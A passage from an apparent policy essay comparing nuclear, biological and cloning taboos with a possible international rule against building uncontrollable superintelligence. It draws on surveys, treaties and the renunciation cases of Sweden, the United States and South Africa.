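Fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other once both could strike back. It does not explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or Britain in the Falklands War in 1982, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, offers a better alternative to the taboo explanation. He thinks nuclear-armed states follow a tradition of non-use out of prudence, and above all because they worry that using the bomb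 would make it easier for others to use it later. A single violation could end such a tradition.

Tannenwald replies that leaders spoke of a prohibition with moral content, and that taboos can survive violations, just as the revelations of child abuse by Catholic priests did not make child abuse more acceptable. Tannenwald also found only scant evidence that precedent worried American officials in the 1950s. By the time of the Gulf War, the two explanations had become hard to separate because officials talked about the taboo and the long-term consequences of breaking it together. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War, insisted in 1997 that using nuclear weapons there would have been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable, and historians cannot determine which reason would have been enough alone.

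Evidence from other countries is more limited. Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's arsenal, thinks Israeli leaders felt both an international prohibition on using nuclear weapons and one of their own during the wars of 1967 and 1973. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia withdrew the promise in 1993, when its conventional forces were weak. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has made many nuclear threats but has fought with conventional weapons, even while losing ground to a country that has no nuclear arms.

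The taboo has lasted partly because its defenders treated any nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose, as crossing a bright line. The United States gave up plans to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives partly because officials wanted to reduce the appeal of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling thought the decisive objection was that such projects would get the world used to nuclear explosions. The neutron bomb, which has less blast and more radiation, arguably fitted the traditional rules of just war better than the warheads already in the arsenal. Protesters opposed it because it would make nuclear war easier to start, and President Carter shelved it in 1978. President Reagan ordered its production three years later, although the taboo against using nuclear weapons held.

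### What the public would approve

Surveys have cast doubt on how widely the public shares the taboo. For *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a mock news story about a nuclear weapons laboratory run by al-Qaeda in Syria. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the researchers varied each option's chance of success. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Opponents of nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies, which fits a tradition of prudence better than a taboo.

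In 2017 Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tried a scenario modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. Iran has attacked an American warship, and an American invasion of Iran has stalled. The president can press on to Tehran, at a cost of 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. The polling firm YouGov showed different respondents different versions of the bombing, and The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* gives the results:

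| Bombing offered in place of the invasion | Share who preferred the bombing |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear, killing two million civilians | 47.7% |

The first two rows differ only in the weapon, so the gap of about eleven points is a fair measure of how much respondents disliked nuclear weapons as such. That shows some aversion, but much less than a taboo would produce. Support was higher still when respondents were asked whether they would back the president's decision, with 60 percent saying they would have approved of the strike that killed two million. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". War on the Rocks suggested that a desire for retribution explained much of the result.

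Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and found considerable support for nuclear strikes in all four countries. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed a representative sample of Russians about using nuclear weapons against NATO countries. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* reports that Russian attitudes had stayed stable despite the war in Ukraine and the threats that came with it.

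The answers are less steady than a taboo should be, and they depend a great deal on what people hear first. In a study summarized in Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022), Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that support for a nuclear attack fell when people were given vivid information about its effects or an explicit risk of retaliation. When UMass Amherst researchers asked 1,500 Americans about the law instead of a war, 83 percent said nuclear strikes on populated areas should never be legal. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on variants of the Iran scenario that its researchers have run since 2019, concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons and that much depends on context and personal quirks.

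A president might decide differently from survey respondents, who don't hear from military advisers or have to justify their choice to allies. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that the fictional Joint Chiefs in the Iran story offered no opinion, whereas in a real crisis foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a strike. Foreign opinion would also affect the decision. An American strategy paper of 1950, which Schwartz (2024) quotes, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that proportionately more people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt it was just.

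Leaders do take some notice of the public, however. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog et al., 2025) gave British members of parliament, and British and American officials, realistic scenarios that varied how strongly the public favoured a nuclear strike. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none (Peace Research Center Prague, *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?*, 2025). A permissive public might have mattered a good deal to Nixon, but it would have made little difference to McNamara, who thought such a strike wrong.

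### A treaty with five exceptions

Most countries accepted a rule on possessing nuclear weapons by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials. In return, they keep the right to nuclear power and other peaceful uses, and every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

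The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as a nuclear-weapon state any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, regardless of how responsibly it behaved. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified.

Negotiators also had to deal with dual use. The American Atomic Energy Commission wanted to leave room for peaceful nuclear explosions, but the treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons from building nuclear explosives of any kind. The chemical convention's general-purpose criterion, which distinguishes chlorine for water treatment from chlorine for weapons by its intended use, would not have worked here because a device built to dig a harbour could also destroy a city.

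India refused to sign. In 1974 it tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten the rules on nuclear trade. India tested again in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-armed state. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, called the existing order "nuclear apartheid". Indian leaders had spent years condemning nuclear weapons as immoral. In its 1999 doctrine, India promised never to use them first and criticized the established nuclear powers for refusing to promise the same even to countries that had none. This was close to what Adler-Nissen calls counter-stigmatization, because India responded to the charge that it had broken one norm by accusing its critics of breaking another.

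The United States imposed sanctions on India after its 1998 nuclear tests but had lifted most of them by the end of 2001. In September 2008, the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rule against selling reactors and fuel to countries that do not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. In exchange, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, accepted inspectors at the civilian ones and repeated a pledge not to test. Supporters of the deal said it brought more of India's program under inspection than isolation had. Critics said India had received a benefit that other countries had earned by giving up the bomb. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

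### The attempt to make possession shameful

The exemption for the five was supposed to be temporary, and more than half a century later they all still have their weapons. *Romanticizing the Bomb*, from the British-American think tank BASIC, describes the anger of countries that think the nuclear powers have broken their promise to work towards disarmament. The 2015 and 2022 conferences to review the treaty ended without an agreed document.

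Some of those countries negotiated a ban without the nuclear powers. In July 2017, after the campaign by ICAN and its allies to stigmatize the bomb, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its parties may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their soil. The treaty therefore bans development as well as use, and it gives no party a special right to keep nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021, and more than seventy states have joined, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico, South Africa and Indonesia.

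None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and neither has any member of NATO, nor Japan, South Korea or Australia, which also rely on American nuclear protection. The United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. But in 2020 the American government wrote to countries that had ratified the treaty to urge them to withdraw, which suggests that it did not consider the treaty meaningless.

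The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had little effect on America's allies, and that effect may be shrinking. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the first meeting of the parties in 2022 but said they would not sign. Germany and Norway did not attend the third meeting, in March 2025. Russia's war had made American protection seem more valuable to them.

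Investors have changed their behavior a little more. In January 2018 ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of the largest in the world, said it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society. Some other investors have similar rules, but several of these, including those of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, predate the treaty. The companies have carried on, since their customers are governments, which will pay for new missiles whether or not pension funds own shares in the manufacturers.

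The public supports abolition more than the experiments on use would suggest. Western publics that approve of nuclear strikes in a hypothetical crisis also tell pollsters that they want their governments to join the 2017 treaty. Support is weaker for giving up their own country's weapons. YouGov's *Most Democrats and one-third of Republicans think it's likely the U.S. will* found that a majority of Americans thought nuclear weapons made the world less safe but were divided on whether the United States should dismantle its arsenal.

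### Does inequality strengthen a rule or discredit it?

Defenders of the unequal rule can point to its results. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, and several countries gave up programs that might have produced a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union would not have supported a treaty in 1968 that required them to disarm at once. Exempting themselves gave them a reason to enforce the rule on everyone else, since each new nuclear power would reduce their advantage. They also had the means to enforce it, including trade, military alliances and seats on the UN Security Council.

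Critics of the exemption reply that if the five permanent members of the Security Council keep nuclear weapons and describe them as essential to their safety, other governments will conclude that the weapons bring safety and status. Survey respondents in two countries were more likely to associate chemical weapons with rogue states and terrorists, and nuclear weapons with modern, powerful countries. Critics also argue that talk of "responsible" nuclear powers turns abolition into a distant ideal and makes deterrence look respectable in the meantime.

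Enforcement is also weaker when the enforcers have nuclear weapons themselves. In June 2025 Israel, which has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has an undeclared arsenal, bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had signed it, and the United States then joined in. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need, so it was reasonable to suspect it of seeking a weapon, but its parliament responded to the attacks by voting to suspend cooperation with the inspectors. Enforcement also depends on agreement among powerful states. Russia voted for sanctions on North Korea for a decade after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but in 2024 it used its veto to disband the panel of UN experts that monitored the sanctions.

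Both sides have a point, but one is about enforcement and the other is about stigma. States that benefit from an unequal rule can enforce it for a long time, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably prevented a good deal of proliferation. But the inequality makes it very hard for possession itself to become shameful. The rule instead stigmatizes a newcomer's attempt to acquire the weapons, and that stigma can fade once the country is strong or useful enough, as India was by 2008, even if it keeps its weapons.

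The five tests separate the two prohibitions clearly:

| Test | Using nuclear weapons | Possessing nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actors do not seriously consider it | Eisenhower did in 1953; by 1991 top officials barely did | Nine governments plan and pay for it every year |
| Those who do it hide or deny it | No case since 1945, though in 1968 the White House denied even studying it | Israel will not confirm its arsenal; the five recognized powers display theirs |
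| The burden of proof is on those who want to go ahead | Yes, increasingly since the 1950s | For newcomers only; elsewhere it falls on those who want to disarm |
| Third parties punish violators at a cost | Untested | North Korea and Iran have faced heavy sanctions; India's were brief |
| Restraint holds when violation would pay | Vietnam is the best evidence that it does | Not for the nine, though many other capable states have held back |

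### If only the United States and China could build it

A rule on superintelligence could copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China, whose companies make nearly all of the most capable AI systems, would keep building, perhaps under agreed limits, and would stop everyone else from catching up. Or the rule could resemble the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and ban superintelligence for every country. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is closer to the 2017 treaty, because a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research in those two countries as well as elsewhere.

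Exempting a few countries makes little sense if the worry is loss of control. The case for letting five countries keep nuclear weapons was that they could control them and would be deterred from using them. An uncontrollable system is dangerous whoever builds it, and if only two countries can build one, a rule that exempts those two prohibits almost nothing. Even without a formal exemption, each of the two governments might in effect exempt itself by agreeing that uncontrollable superintelligence is abhorrent but insisting that its own would be controllable, much as the nuclear powers condemn nuclear weapons in irresponsible hands.

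A universal rule would burden the two leading countries most, because they would give up something they could actually have. Most other countries would give up only a remote possibility, and their duties would be practical, such as reporting large data centres or not sheltering companies that had moved abroad to escape the rule. A few would matter more because they could obstruct a project they could not carry out themselves. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them.

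American export controls on chips are the closest thing so far to an unequal rule on AI, and the excluded countries have not treated them as a moral norm. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, chiefly on military grounds. China complained to the World Trade Organization, invested heavily in its own chip industry and restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned at a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, much the same complaint that India had made about nuclear weapons.

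Friendly countries objected as well. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that gave eighteen allies and partners nearly free access to advanced chips and capped sales to most of the rest of the world. Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India were in the capped group. Polish ministers protested, and the European Commission complained that the rule split the European Union by capping sales to some members but not others. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, saying it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status".

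These were disputes about access to a useful product, and governments might react differently to a ban on something they had come to fear. Countries without nuclear weapons did much to stigmatize their use, working through the United Nations over US objections, because the taboo was their main protection. Countries that cannot build superintelligence would have the same reason to want a ban that covered the United States and China, but far less reason to help enforce one that exempted those two.

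## States that gave up weapons they could build

Sweden, the United States and South Africa each gave up a weapon of mass destruction when no treaty required it. Sweden ended its nuclear weapons program in 1968, before it had a bomb, the United States renounced its germ weapons in 1969, and South Africa took apart six finished nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. All three gave up making the weapons as well as using them, but it is unclear how much stigma influenced their decisions.

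### Sweden postpones its bomb

A few weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Sweden's military leaders asked the country's new defence research agency, FOA, how Sweden might use the technology. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, by the historian Thomas Jonter (2019), describes how a weapons program developed within the civilian one. A state-controlled company built heavy-water reactors that could run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for bombs, and FOA planned an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons. By 1968 Sweden still lacked a reprocessing plant, a reliable supply of heavy water and a finished delivery system. But it could have produced weapons within a few years, according to Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010).

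Sweden's decision belonged largely to Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, who had studied some physics and at first wanted the bomb. In 1954 the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons, mainly to repel an invasion. The Conservatives came out in favour, but Erlander's Social Democrats split. Inga Thorsson, the head of the party's women's federation, announced that the federation would publicly oppose the bomb.

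Erlander proposed to wait, arguing that the government did not know enough about production and that a Swedish decision could disrupt disarmament talks between the superpowers. In 1958 parliament paid for research on protection against nuclear attack and left the question of a bomb open. A party committee postponed the decision again in 1959 and ruled out any research aimed directly at making a weapon. FOA still studied weapon designs and costs, but labeled the work as protection research.

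The delay gave opponents time to organize. Churches, unions and temperance societies joined the campaign, and newspapers and magazines printed nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes wanted the bomb and 36 percent did not. By 1965, 17 percent wanted it and 69 percent were against. Erlander told his foreign minister in 1961 that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable, but he kept this from the public. American intelligence reports in the National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?* describe Swedlund's successor repeatedly asking for money for weapons research in the mid-1960s, while Erlander, who had privately decided against the bomb, kept putting him off.

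By then the armed forces were divided too. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, while the air force worried that it would have to give up a new fighter aircraft if the country built a bomb.

The United States had firmly opposed a Swedish bomb since 1960, and it had leverage because Sweden wanted American missiles. It had also cut the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors cheaper to run than Sweden's heavy-water ones, and buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for weapons. Sweden received no formal guarantee of protection. A 1960 American policy paper favoured helping Sweden against a Soviet attack. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedes, but their commanders came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden.

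### The United States discards its germ weapons

By 1969 the US Army had produced anthrax, tularaemia and other agents at a plant in Arkansas, and trials over the Pacific had indicated that aircraft could spread such agents across very large areas. But chemical and biological weapons had become a political embarrassment. In 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after a nerve gas test, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, urged a review, and the White House ordered one in May 1969.

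Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, privately circulated a paper on the Geneva Protocol that September. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists it among the key documents. Meselson argued, mainly on strategic grounds, that a country with nuclear weapons did not need germ weapons, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open, but Laird and a panel of the president's science advisers did not.

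Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969, a week after the National Security Council discussed it. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he called the consequences of germ warfare unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and warned of global epidemics. The speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying in private that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

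In 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in exchange. The decision brought good publicity during an unpopular war and helped a British proposal become the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then violated it through Biopreparat, a secret weapons program.

The US Army destroyed its stocks of biological weapons in the early 1970s. The CIA disobeyed a later order to destroy toxins and kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, as Senate investigators revealed in 1975. Defensive research remained legal, and its limits were vague. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that American researchers had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials defended the work as a way to understand the threat.

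### South Africa dismantles six bombs

South Africa had a nuclear arsenal that hardly anyone knew about. President F. W. de Klerk revealed it to parliament on 24 March 1993, in the *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993). The government had planned seven devices and completed six. De Klerk dated the decision to build them to 1974, while Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, put the formal decision in 1978. South African leaders wanted the bombs mainly for bargaining. If war threatened, they planned to reveal them privately to the United States and other powers, hoping that one of them would intervene. If that failed, they would announce the bombs publicly and perhaps test one.

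Van Wyk and Möser found a September 1988 memorandum in which the foreign ministry attacked this strategy. The ministry asked who the target of such a weapon could be in the "sparsely populated openness of Africa". It pointed out that the suspected bomb had not deterred sanctions or attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), and that confirming its existence might provoke the superpowers to strike first. The ministry also thought South Africans would take more pride in belonging to the international community than in depending on nuclear weapons.

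De Klerk became president in 1989 and told officials that November to end South Africa's nuclear weapons program. He signed the order to begin dismantling, dated 26 February 1990 (*Republic of South Africa, 'Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons'*, 1990). A professor of nuclear physics audited the work to make sure that no material was missing and that the design records had been destroyed. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991.

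In the 1993 speech, de Klerk said that Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was to become independent and the Cold War was over, so the bombs had become superfluous and an obstacle to foreign relations. He mentioned hostile world opinion only after these points. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), an intelligence brief from the next day, attributed the disarmament to reduced regional threats. De Klerk later added a moral reason, calling it "unspeakable" to think of destroying a neighbour's city, but Van Wyk and Möser are wary of that claim. In Gulf News' *South Africa*, de Klerk also doubted that the arsenal had ever made sense.

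Some people suspect that South Africa's white government wanted to keep the bombs from the ANC, which was likely to take power, but this is not settled. Niel Barnard, then the head of intelligence, said that this was an important reason. A senior nuclear official who helped with the dismantling said that de Klerk never raised it, and Robin Möser found no support for it in the archives or in interviews for the book *Disarming Apartheid*. In a review of the book, MacKinnon (2025) regrets that it says so little about the ANC's position.

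South Africa benefited from giving up its nuclear weapons. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions, and South Africa returned to the general conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency after twelve years away. It also kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs, and later governments have resisted American efforts to get them to give it up.

### Which explanations survive the three cases

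In the 1990s Scott Sagan set out three models of why states build nuclear weapons: to protect themselves, to serve domestic interests, or to gain status under prevailing norms. A state might give up its weapons when any of these reasons weakens.

South Africa is the best case for the security model, since the threat on its borders shrank just before it disarmed. But its foreign ministry was already arguing against the bomb three months before the Angolan settlement, and the reduced threat does not explain why de Klerk destroyed the bombs instead of storing them. The model fits Sweden less well, because the Soviet Union was still close by in 1965 and Sweden had no ally, though its officers believed the United States would help. For the United States, security was a reason to give up a weapon, because weaker enemies might copy it.

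Domestic interests mattered in all three countries, mainly because few people depended on the weapons. Sweden's armed services preferred other equipment. By 1989 Armscor, the company that made South Africa's bombs, saw a better future in satellites and conventional delivery systems, and the atomic energy corporation wanted the country to join the treaty. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001) draws on dozens of interviews to examine these organizational interests alongside security and international pressure.

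The political scientist Etel Solingen thinks the economy matters more. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), she argues that leaders who rely on foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would alarm their partners, while leaders of closed economies have less to lose. De Klerk's hopes for nuclear commerce fit this theory, and so does Sweden's switch to cheap American fuel. The South African evidence is confounded, however, because the harshest sanctions were a response to apartheid, which de Klerk was dismantling at the same time as the bombs. The theory explains little about Nixon's decision, which put no American trade at stake.

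Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that whether leaders want the bomb depends on how they see their nation. Those who combine fear of a foreign enemy with fierce national pride want it, and such leaders are rare. De Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, roughly fits this theory. Erlander fits less well because he changed his mind about the bomb without any obvious change in his idea of Sweden. The public's idea of the country may have mattered more. The Stimson Center's *Atomic Bombast* argues that Swedish leaders' constant praise of disarmament and neutrality helped create a national feeling against nuclear weapons, and that the leaders then feared the political consequences of going against it.

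Maria Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) distinguishes between leaders who come to believe the bomb is a mistake, those who still want it but fear disapproval, and those who copy countries they admire. Erlander seems to have been persuaded that the bomb was a mistake. De Klerk's speech reads more like a response to disapproval, since he mentioned world opinion along with the advantages of joining the treaty.

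Of the three states, Sweden provides the strongest evidence that norms mattered. Public opinion turned against the bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed and while the Soviet threat remained, but the United States also pressed Sweden not to build one. In 2010, Jonter listed stronger international norms among the causes of Sweden's decision. His 2019 summary left them out and stressed public opposition, American policy, the conflict with civilian nuclear power and Erlander's skill.

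The Geneva Protocol had condemned gas and germ weapons together, which makes the American case a useful comparison. Nixon's order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, published by the Office of the Historian, told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately. The United States then gave up germ weapons but kept gas for retaliation. If stigma had decided the matter, the United States should have given up both, since the two differed mainly in military value.

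Several conditions made renunciation cheaper, whatever the leaders' motives:

| Condition | Sweden | United States | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute | Fighter aircraft; cheap reactor fuel | Nuclear weapons, and gas for retaliation | A peace settlement with its neighbours |
| A protector | The United States, or so its officers believed | Did not need one | None |
| A small or divided lobby | The services competed for money | Yes, though the Joint Chiefs objected | Yes, and Armscor had lost interest |
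| Doubtful utility | Increasingly, from about 1960 | On the battlefield, despite successful trials | Yes, in a bush war |

### Governments and voters can change their minds

South Korea had a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1970s and abandoned it under American pressure. In a Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 adults in late August 2026, 65 percent favoured South Korea having nuclear weapons and 30 percent opposed it (Kim Da-un, iNews24, 2026). Support was 78 percent among conservative voters and 60 percent among supporters of the governing Democratic Party. Since 70 percent thought South Korea's forces were stronger than the North's, fear of defeat does not seem to explain this support.

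Doubts about US protection may explain more. Reporting the same poll, the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026) noted that President Trump had just ordered a sharp cut in the main annual military exercise with South Korea. That month, *S. Koreans' views of US, under Trump, plunge to two-decade low* (The Star, 2026) described a Pew survey showing that South Koreans' opinion of the United States had fallen. Another survey, reported in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026), indicated that support for nuclear weapons in either country could rise rapidly if the other acquired them first.

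South Korea remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and building a bomb would meet opposition abroad. In a poll reported in The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026), 71 percent of Americans opposed South Korea having one.

In Europe the debate is mostly about relying on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. In March 2025 President Macron offered to discuss extending France's nuclear deterrent to its allies, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should explore options involving nuclear weapons. According to Maressa (2026), in *Analyse*, by July 2026 France and the United States both wanted to place their nuclear weapons in more parts of Europe, which strained the Nordic countries' nuclear-free policy.

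Sweden, once a leading campaigner for disarmament, joined NATO in 2024. In 2026 its government announced that Swedish fighter jets would take part that October in Steadfast Noon, the alliance's annual nuclear exercise (*Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026). When asked in 2025 about rumours of a new Swedish bomb program, the chief of defence, Michael Claesson, said there was no plan to restart one "right now" (Allen, 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*), but he did not say that restarting one would be wrong.

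The three renunciations do poorly on the first of the five tests, because every government seriously considered its weapon. Erlander's government studied the bomb for more than a decade, and Nixon and de Klerk both held formal reviews. Concealment is ambiguous evidence. FOA used "protection" as a cover for weapons work, which suggests that the work had become hard to defend in Sweden, but South Africa's secrecy was part of its bargaining strategy.

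Sweden offers good evidence that the burden of proof shifted to those who wanted nuclear weapons. Its commander-in-chief demanded them in 1954 but by 1965 was calling the decision a political matter and asking only for research money. South Africa's former president F. W. de Klerk recalled that nobody argued forcefully for keeping the country's bombs. Outsiders punished South Africa, but mainly for apartheid, and the United States relied more on incentives with Sweden.

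The last test is whether restraint holds when a state would benefit from abandoning it. The United States did not resume making germ weapons after learning how badly the Soviet Union had cheated. That is some evidence that restraint can hold, but the United States still had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain. Sweden responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine by joining NATO for protection, so we don't know what it would have done without that option.

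### What a state able to build superintelligence would give up

The United States and China have no protector that could compensate them for giving up superintelligence. A smaller country might accept American guarantees or access to American AI in exchange for restraint, as Sweden accepted reactor fuel, but the United States and China could only reassure each other.

The AI lobby is not small. Armscor, South Africa's state arms company, could move to satellites, but an AI company would need a business that did not depend on ever more capable models.

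A substitute is a more plausible reason for governments to give up uncontrollable superintelligence. AI that its makers can control might provide much of the medical, commercial and military benefit that governments want. Nixon could similarly give up biological weapons because the United States had other weapons. A substitute would work only if governments believed that controllable AI was good enough and that no rival was secretly building something better.

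Doubtful utility may be the strongest of the four conditions. A weapon its owner cannot control is of little use, and Nixon gave much the same reason for renouncing biological weapons. But a government that expected to control its superintelligence would see it as a decisive advantage, and its researchers would have a strong incentive to encourage that expectation.

In the 1950s, Erlander only had to persuade both sides to wait, not win a vote on banning the bomb. That method may be easier to copy than his decision. The equivalent for AI is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. Sweden could wait safely because its bomb was years away and no rival would gain a decisive lead in the meantime. Waiting is riskier in a close race. A pause that allowed safety research would also have to define safety research better than Sweden defined protection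 research, since work on controlling powerful systems can also help to build them.

Verification would be harder as well. South Africa's auditor could account for uranium by the gram, but a trained AI model is a set of files. An inspector who watched a company delete them could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

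## Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Outside weapons, the closest precedents for a development taboo concern the making of children. People who object to a human clone, or to a child whose inherited genes someone has deliberately altered, mostly object to creating that child at all, whatever happens afterwards. The stigma covers a small part of a large and respectable field, because each condemned procedure has a relative that uses much the same laboratory methods and that many countries permit:

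| Procedure | What scientists do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | Put the nucleus of a body cell into an emptied egg, then start a pregnancy | A child with almost the same genes as the donor |
| Therapeutic cloning | Make the embryo in the same way, but take stem cells from it after a few days | Cells for research or treatment, and no birth |
| Heritable editing | Change the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, then start a pregnancy | A child who can pass the change on |
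| Somatic editing | Change the DNA in a patient's body cells | A treated patient whose children do not normally inherit the change |

Somatic gene editing is already used in medicine. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a sickle cell treatment that uses CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

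### From Dolly to a divided vote

In February 1997 news broke that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely describes the reaction in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020). Dolly was the one success after some 250 failures, but discussion turned immediately to cloning humans, which nobody had tried, and governments hurried to ban it.

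The Council of Europe issued a protocol in 1998 against creating "a human being genetically identical to another human being". In 2001, Britain passed a law within weeks of a court finding that its older rules did not cover cloned embryos. In the United States, members of both parties introduced bills in Congress, but The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* records that none became law. Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies, but members disagreed about therapeutic cloning, which destroys an embryo.

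The same disagreement defeated a treaty against reproductive cloning that France and Germany proposed at the United Nations in 2001. By 2003 there were two rival proposals, and the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists their sponsors. Costa Rica, the United States and more than forty other countries wanted to ban all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide about other kinds. That November Iran, speaking for the Islamic states, moved to postpone the matter for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79.

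Delegates gave up on a treaty the following year and settled for a declaration, which the General Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. In the non-binding text, the Assembly asked states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government could read that as a ban on all human cloning or only on the kinds it judged incompatible with those principles. President Bush, whose officials had worked for the text behind the scenes, said that the world had called cloning "an affront to human dignity" (The Washington Times, 2005).

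The vote understates how widely governments opposed cloning babies. When the UN's legal committee approved the text a few weeks earlier, Britain voted against it while calling reproductive cloning an "abhorrent prospect", and China said it had always opposed such experiments. Canada and Norway had banned both kinds of cloning at home and still voted no. According to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), Singapore's delegate complained that people who wanted to stop useful medical research had "hijacked" a concern that everyone shared. Campaigners against uncontrollable superintelligence could lose a similar consensus by insisting that any ban also cover AI that many governments want.

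### The cloners who fell silent

The lack of a treaty does not seem to have mattered much, since nobody is known to have cloned a person. Greely is puzzled that people have even stopped threatening to do it.

In the first years after Dolly, several people said they would clone humans, including a physicist named Richard Seed. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started cloned pregnancies but never announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had instructed them to clone people, ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the FDA stopped them. They moved to the Bahamas and by 2004 claimed to have produced 14 cloned children, but would not let anyone test them.

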